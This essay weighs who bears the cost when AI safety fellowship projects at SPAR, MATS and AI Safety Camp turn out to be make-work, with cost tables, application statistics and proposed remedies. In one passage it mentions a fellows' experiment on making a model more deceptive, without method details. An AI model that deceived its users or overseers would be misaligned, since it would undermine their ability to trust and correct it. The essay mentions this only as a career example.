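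The same critics had found in their own work with science majors that students who could make relevant discoveries felt more ownership, but repeating experiments, troubleshooting and solving problems seemed to matter even more. They also cited evidence that students need more than 36 hours of research to get some of the benefits. A typical AI Safety Camp project, at a hundred hours, is long enough, but a weekend hackathon probably isn't.

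These students were biology undergraduates, whereas many alignment newcomers already have a degree or a career behind them. Still, the findings suggest that a project can be good training without a useful result if the newcomer has to struggle with it. Reproducing a well-known alignment experiment involves that kind of struggle, because the first attempt usually fails and the newcomer can check their result against the published one. The ranking of three old chat models lacks it, because there is little to troubleshoot and no way to notice a mistake.

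A newcomer probably also learns from having a user. The research group that needs to configure its sabotage monitor will ask whether both versions had the same false alarm rate, and whether 250 planted cases are enough. The newcomer has to answer, and may have to redo the work. Nobody is likely to ask such questions about a result that won't affect any decision, unless the mentor does.

So the researcher-as-product defense can justify an ambitious failure or a replication, but it is a poor defense of make-work.

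A program could test how much a project's usefulness affects a newcomer's later research without turning anyone away. A mentor would prepare pairs of equally difficult projects, one answering a question that a named person needs answered and the other reproducing a known result. A coin toss would decide which project each newcomer gets. Some months later, reviewers who didn't know about the coin toss would grade everyone's next piece of research. With 20 newcomers in each group, the test would detect only a very large difference, so several programs would have to run it.

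## Who pays when a project turns out to be make-work?

When a project turns out to be make-work, newcomers bear most of the loss if the program is unpaid, and the funder bears most of it if the program offers stipends. Mentors lose time in both cases, though some also gain from a project even if its result is useless. An unpaid program has little financial reason to stop a pointless project, because the wasted hours cost it almost nothing.

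### Two projects with about the same hours

SPAR's spring 2026 round ran for 13 weeks, from February 16 to May 16. Over a round, four newcomers who each work 10 hours a week put in 520 hours together, and a mentor who works five hours a week puts in 65. SPAR told newcomers in 2025 that it didn't pay them, and this example assumes that hasn't changed.

A fellow in the summer 2026 round of MATS had 12 weeks, a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget, plus housing, meals and travel. Twelve weeks at 40 hours a week is 480 hours of work, almost as much as the whole SPAR team.

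Comparing the losses requires a price for people's time. The table uses $25 for a newcomer's hour, the rate Dovetail paid its fellows, and $100 for a mentor's hour, which is a guess. It also counts both projects' full compute budgets as spent.

| | SPAR team of four | One MATS fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' hours | 520 | 480 |
| Mentor's hours (assumed) | 65 | 36 |
| Stipend | $0 | $15,000 |
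| Compute | $500 (assumed) | $12,000 |
| Housing, meals and travel | $0 | $9,000 (assumed) |
| Newcomers' loss | $13,000 | $0 |
| Mentor's loss | $6,500 | $3,600 |
| Funder's loss | $500 | $36,000 |

If a SPAR project and a MATS project both turn out to be make-work, the newcomers bear 65% of the loss at SPAR, and the funder bears 91% of the loss at MATS. These figures count all the hours as lost, because a better project would have taught the newcomers at least as much. They exclude staff salaries.

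The SPAR column depends heavily on the assumptions. If the mentor's time is worth more than $200 an hour, the mentor loses more than the four newcomers combined. SPAR's teams in fall 2025 averaged about two and a half people, and the threshold for a team of that size is $125 an hour. SPAR also lets projects apply for up to $30,000 for research expenses. If a team spent all of it, the funder would bear about 60% of the loss, but ranking three old chat models costs less than $30,000.

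The zero in the MATS column won't be right for everyone either. A software engineer who takes unpaid leave from a $150,000 job gives up about $35,000 in pay over 12 weeks, which is $20,000 more than the stipend.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $2.32 million for research projects in the winter 2024–25 round of MATS. The cohort table lists 73 people from that round and may be missing some, so the grants came to at most about $32,000 per fellow.

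Nobody has published the share of projects that are make-work. If it were one in ten, the summer 2026 round of MATS would have wasted $324,000 in stipends and compute. SPAR's spring round, with 130 projects and teams of the usual size, would have wasted about 4,200 hours of newcomers' time, or more than two working years. The MATS loss would come out of somebody's budget, while the SPAR loss would hardly show up in any accounts.

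### The stakes for funders are rising

For winter 2027, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month of compute on technical tracks. That comes to as much as $60,000 per fellow over the 12 weeks, more than twice the previous summer's $27,000.

In its autumn 2026 terms, MATS says that over 80% of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, with $7,680 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for compute. An extension therefore costs the funder between $94,000 and $188,000, far more than the original 12 weeks. A fellow can change direction when the extension starts, but if a make-work project continues, the funder loses that money too.

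AI Safety Camp has worked with much less money. When its organizers sought funding for the tenth edition, their smallest budget was $58,000, nearly all of it four months' salary for two people. It included no stipends, no support for teams after they had started, and no time for evaluation. The normal budget was $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends.

The normal budget would still have left most of the risk with the newcomers. It allowed about $1,000 for each team member, while someone who works 10 hours a week for 12 weeks would earn $3,000 at Dovetail's rate. Money spent on stipends also can't fund more places. For the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp wanted an extra $230,000 to pay more than 150 people, which is almost enough to run four more camps on the cheapest budget. As a compromise, it offered stipends only to participants who said the money would help their work. In early 2026,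 *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked for at least $20,000 and set a goal of $90,000, which is less than half the cost of the stipends proposed for the eleventh edition.

The organizers have borne some of the cost too, by running the ninth edition as volunteers. Their work was worth at least $56,000 at the salaries in their own budget.

The normal budget included an additional $70,000 for staff, which would have paid for helping teams during their projects. That is $1,750 for each of the 40 projects the organizers hoped for. The time a lead and three team members spend on a project is worth about $12,000 at $25 an hour, so the extra support would pay for itself if it kept about six of the 40 projects from being make-work. It is hard to say whether it would. But a funder who pays only for the cheapest version saves money partly by accepting a greater risk of wasting newcomers' time.

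### What newcomers lose besides hours

One newcomer spent 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on a project that began at AI Safety Camp in 2023. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, the newcomer calls this an over-investment and says the team should have stopped after its presentation at the end of the camp and published what it had. If the hours were spread evenly, more than 300 came after the camp. The extra work led to a paper at a NeurIPS workshop, which most programs would count as a success, but the newcomer didn't think the extra months had improved the results.

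This was a risky bet, not necessarily make-work, but it shows that a project can keep taking up a newcomer's time after the program ends. A program's own estimate of hours will leave out most of that time.

Others risk their income. Kairos, which runs SPAR, reported in 2026 that more people were dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to enter AI safety. Kairos took this as a sign that its programs were getting results faster than expected. It may be right about its most promising participants, but someone who leaves a job and then gets a pointless project loses income as well as 130 hours.

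In the comments on *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, one person reported seeing people pressured to quit their jobs or studies and made to feel uncommitted if they didn't, even when quitting would leave their families short of money. Another had worked full-time on reducing AI risk for five years without a salary and had spent most of their savings, but was content with the choice. Somebody with children or student loans can't make the same choice, so unpaid programs also affect who gets to become a researcher.

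Make-work can also harm people with long experience in other fields. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years in other professions, who called entering the field the most complicated career transition they had made. A wasted first project can use up the few months that someone like this had set aside to try.

A newcomer can also get a good result and have nothing to show for it. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes how a newcomer's MATS team tested an idea for making a model more deceptive. It worked, and they wrote it up in a day or two. Their mentor asked them not to publish it, in case it helped make AI systems more capable. The newcomer disagreed about the danger but accepted the decision, and felt less inclined to take initiative for the rest of the program. About a year later, Apollo Research demonstrated an improved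 version of the idea at an international summit. The project clearly wasn't make-work, but an employer reading the newcomer's CV at the time would have had little way to tell.

### Mentors, and the people who didn't get in

The 65 hours in the SPAR ledger would otherwise have gone into the mentor's own research. For its fall 2025 round, SPAR expected most mentors to spend 2 to 15 hours a week, so a mentor at the top of that range could lose nearly 200 hours in 13 weeks. In the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, mentors gave the program 8.2 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it, while fellows gave it 9.2. The mentors' score is still good for people who volunteer their time, but it is an average over the whole round, so we can't tell from it how the mentors of failed projects felt.

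Readers and reviewers lose a few minutes each, which adds up only when there are many pointless papers.

Rejected applicants lose a lot of time. About 2,200 people applied for the 120 or so places at MATS in summer 2026. MATS says the first application for its autumn round takes one to two hours. If the summer application took an hour and a half, the people who didn't get an offer spent about 3,100 hours on it. About 600 applicants reached the last stage. If that stage took another five hours, the 480 who were turned down there spent 2,400 more. On these assumptions, rejected applicants spent a total of 46 hours for every place, roughly a tenth of the time a fellow then works.

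MATS learned very little from some of this effort. The analysis of selection at MATS found that, in three earlier cohorts, scores on a standard coding test helped predict who would be admitted but were unrelated to mentors' later ratings of those admitted. Almost everyone admitted had presumably done well on the test, which makes a relationship harder to see, but the analysis still recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

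Rejected applicants lose out in these ways even if every project is excellent. When a place goes to a make-work project, the extra loss falls on applicants to any better project that the program turned down to make room for the make-work one. MATS put 63 people on its waitlist, and the next in line would probably have got the same mentor and much the same project, so they missed a stipend and a line on their CV but not a chance to do useful research.

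SPAR gives applicants unusually good information about their chances. Its *Advice for applying* reports that in fall 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got into at least one, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. It also reports that SPAR's most popular project had 249 applications and the least popular had five.

These figures give people a reason to send more applications, even though each one becomes less likely to succeed. If applications succeeded independently of each other, 13% would mean about a 9% chance per application for the first group, and 33% would mean about 5% for the second. The odds have also fallen since then. Kairos reported that SPAR received 6,000 applications for somewhat more than 500 places in its latest round, up from 2,400 applications six months earlier.

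*Stop Applying And Get To Work* reports that its writer spent about seven months mainly on applications before deciding that this was a poor use of time. In the comments, the writer proposed that programs start with a form that takes under 15 minutes and tell applicants without experience when their chance is below 1%. If MATS had used such a form to choose the same 600 people, and only they had filled in the longer application, applicants together would have spent about 1,450 hours on this stage instead of 3,300. The form would have to identify those people nearly as well as the full application does, which is doubtful. But applications are a weak guide anyway, explaining between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in the three cohorts with data.

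### Are participants responsible because they are adults?

Linda Linsefors gave the clearest defense of letting newcomers carry the risk. In the 2024 discussion about AI Safety Camp, Linsefors anticipated the question of how the camp avoids wasting people's time if it accepts almost any project that seems worth a try. Linsefors answered that participants are adults and the camp lets them decide for themselves, after telling them what to expect and requiring project leads to publish a plan detailed enough to judge.

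Linsefors reported that one person from the previous camp regretted joining because they could have learned more doing something else. Linsefors took this seriously, but regularly met alumni who said how useful the camp had been, and concluded that it was clearly worthwhile overall.

One regret among about 52 camp participants is low, but it is probably an undercount, because unhappy people don't always tell the organizer. Some regrets also come later. The newcomer with the 453 hours was at a camp in the same year, and their complaint was mostly about the months after it.

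The argument has some merit, since most newcomers have a degree or a job, they can leave at any time, and nobody at the camp promises them a discovery. Linsefors also thought that people need the freedom to follow their own ideas, because the solution to alignment is quite likely something nobody has thought of yet. An organizer who blocked every project that looked pointless would sometimes block a useful one.

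But this depends on whether a newcomer can tell a useful project from make-work by reading a plan, which is much harder than judging whether the plan is feasible. The camp does check each project's *theory of change*, an account of how the work would help reduce the risk from AI. Linsefors discussed this with the lead of every project in Linsefors's part of the camp. For the ninth edition, the organizers turned down about a third of the proposals on stopping AI and a fifth of the rest.

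A project can pass that check and still be make-work. A newcomer could justify the plan to rank three old chat models by saying that developers need to know which models refuse harmful requests in order to build safer ones. The argument is reasonable and consistent, and most newcomers would accept it because they don't know the field well enough to see that nobody needs the ranking.

Even people who give career advice can miss this. One researcher spent months telling others that they could work on interpretability, without asking how it would prevent a disaster. When the researcher later worked backwards from the disaster, they couldn't connect their own work to it. Habryka and an alumnus at Apollo disagreed about the quality of the camp's projects, so an applicant choosing between 30 plans can't be expected to judge them correctly.

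So the argument justifies exposing newcomers to risks they know about, but not letting organizers or mentors withhold information from them, such as what happened to the lead's last project.

AI Safety Camp does fairly well by this standard, at least since it published what each team in its tenth edition produced. That record isn't quite a complete guide to the risk, because the camp took applications for 32 projects and the record covers 27, so a few projects presumably never started or fell apart. SPAR shows applicants selected successes. On its advice page, it explains how to find projects with less competition and says that any SPAR project offers valuable experience, but it doesn't suggest asking what a mentor's earlier projects led to. MATS publishes papers, so an applicant can look up a mentor's successes but not the projects that never led to a paper.

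### Who gains from a useless result

Linsefors said that project leads were happy to give their time to the camp in exchange for extra hands. The SPAR mentor in the example gets eight hours of unpaid work for every hour of supervision. If that work saves the mentor time, the project wasn't make-work, even if nobody else sees the result. But mentors can gain from make-work too. SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* tells junior mentors that they can test their fit for leading research, and they can do that with a project nobody needs. They may also become authors on a paper.

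Programs gain even from make-work because they count projects, papers and careers. SPAR advertised its spring 2026 round as the largest of any AI safety research fellowship by number of projects, and a pointless project adds as much to that total as a good one. When Kairos announced that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years, its main evidence of impact was that about 80 participants had gone on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. That is a reasonable measure for an organization that wants to bring people into the field, but a newcomer who does make-work and then gets hired is a success by that measure, and Kairos has no obvious reason to find out about the make-work.

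Make-work projects can continue even when everyone acts in good faith. The mentor usually believes in the project, and the organizers have many others to look after, so the newcomers are often the only ones with a strong reason to stop. They are also the least able to tell when they should.

### Keeping the loss small

The easiest remedy is to stop early. If the SPAR team gives up after three weeks, it loses 120 newcomer hours and 15 mentor hours instead of 520 and 65, and has ten weeks left for something else. SPAR has required a report at the midpoint, but by then the team has used half its hours. A report also helps only if someone reads it to decide whether the project should continue, preferably someone other than the mentor who proposed it.

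Stopping is easier for people who work alone. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, boristhebrave describes a sabbatical spent learning AI safety through independent projects. Some produced useful output, and others "failed fast". Someone on a five-person team has to persuade four others first, which is easier if the team agreed on a stopping date and condition before starting. One researcher, in a list of mistakes from two years of research, thought they had stayed attached to one idea for too long and should have compared it with simpler methods much sooner. That comparison would be a good stopping condition for many experimental projects.

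The best time to stop a MATS project is before the extension. The first 10 or 12 weeks work as a paid trial, since the fellow has an income while everyone finds out whether the project is promising. More than 80% of fellows continue after the trial, but more of them might drop their original projects if MATS asked each fellow to justify their research question again before it paid for another six months.

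Asking who will use the result would prevent some make-work from starting. SPAR already asks mentors for a clear theory of change, and it could also ask them to name someone who would act on the result. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* similarly recommends that people without a place in a program find out who is already working on a problem, ask what those people need, and make a specific offer. One person in the discussion had handed over the organization that runs the resources on aisafety.com to a volunteer who had proved reliably helpful.

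This approach almost guarantees that somebody wants the work, but the newcomer is still unpaid. One reader suggested that every rejection letter should link to the post. Another felt uneasy about this because it could sound as if the program was declining to pay people and then telling them to do the work for free. A short paid task from the person who needs the result would avoid this problem. At $25 an hour, 20 hours of work costs $500, and someone who won't pay that much may not need the result.

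Publishing null results can save other people time. The boristhebrave post covers only failed projects that still produced something worth reporting, which seems like the right standard. If the question was pointless, a full write-up wastes readers' time as well as the researchers'. The most useful thing to publish then may be a sentence in the program's records explaining why nobody needed the answer, so that the next mentor doesn't propose the same project.

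Kairos plans to hire research managers to support SPAR's newer mentors, and these managers could catch weak projects while they are still easy to change. It is also piloting Talent Commons, a database of program participants who have agreed to be listed, which organizations can search. Applicants would benefit from a similar database of mentors that lists every project a mentor has run, how long it took, what came of it, and a former team member to contact. New mentors would have no projects listed at first, but applicants could at least see that.
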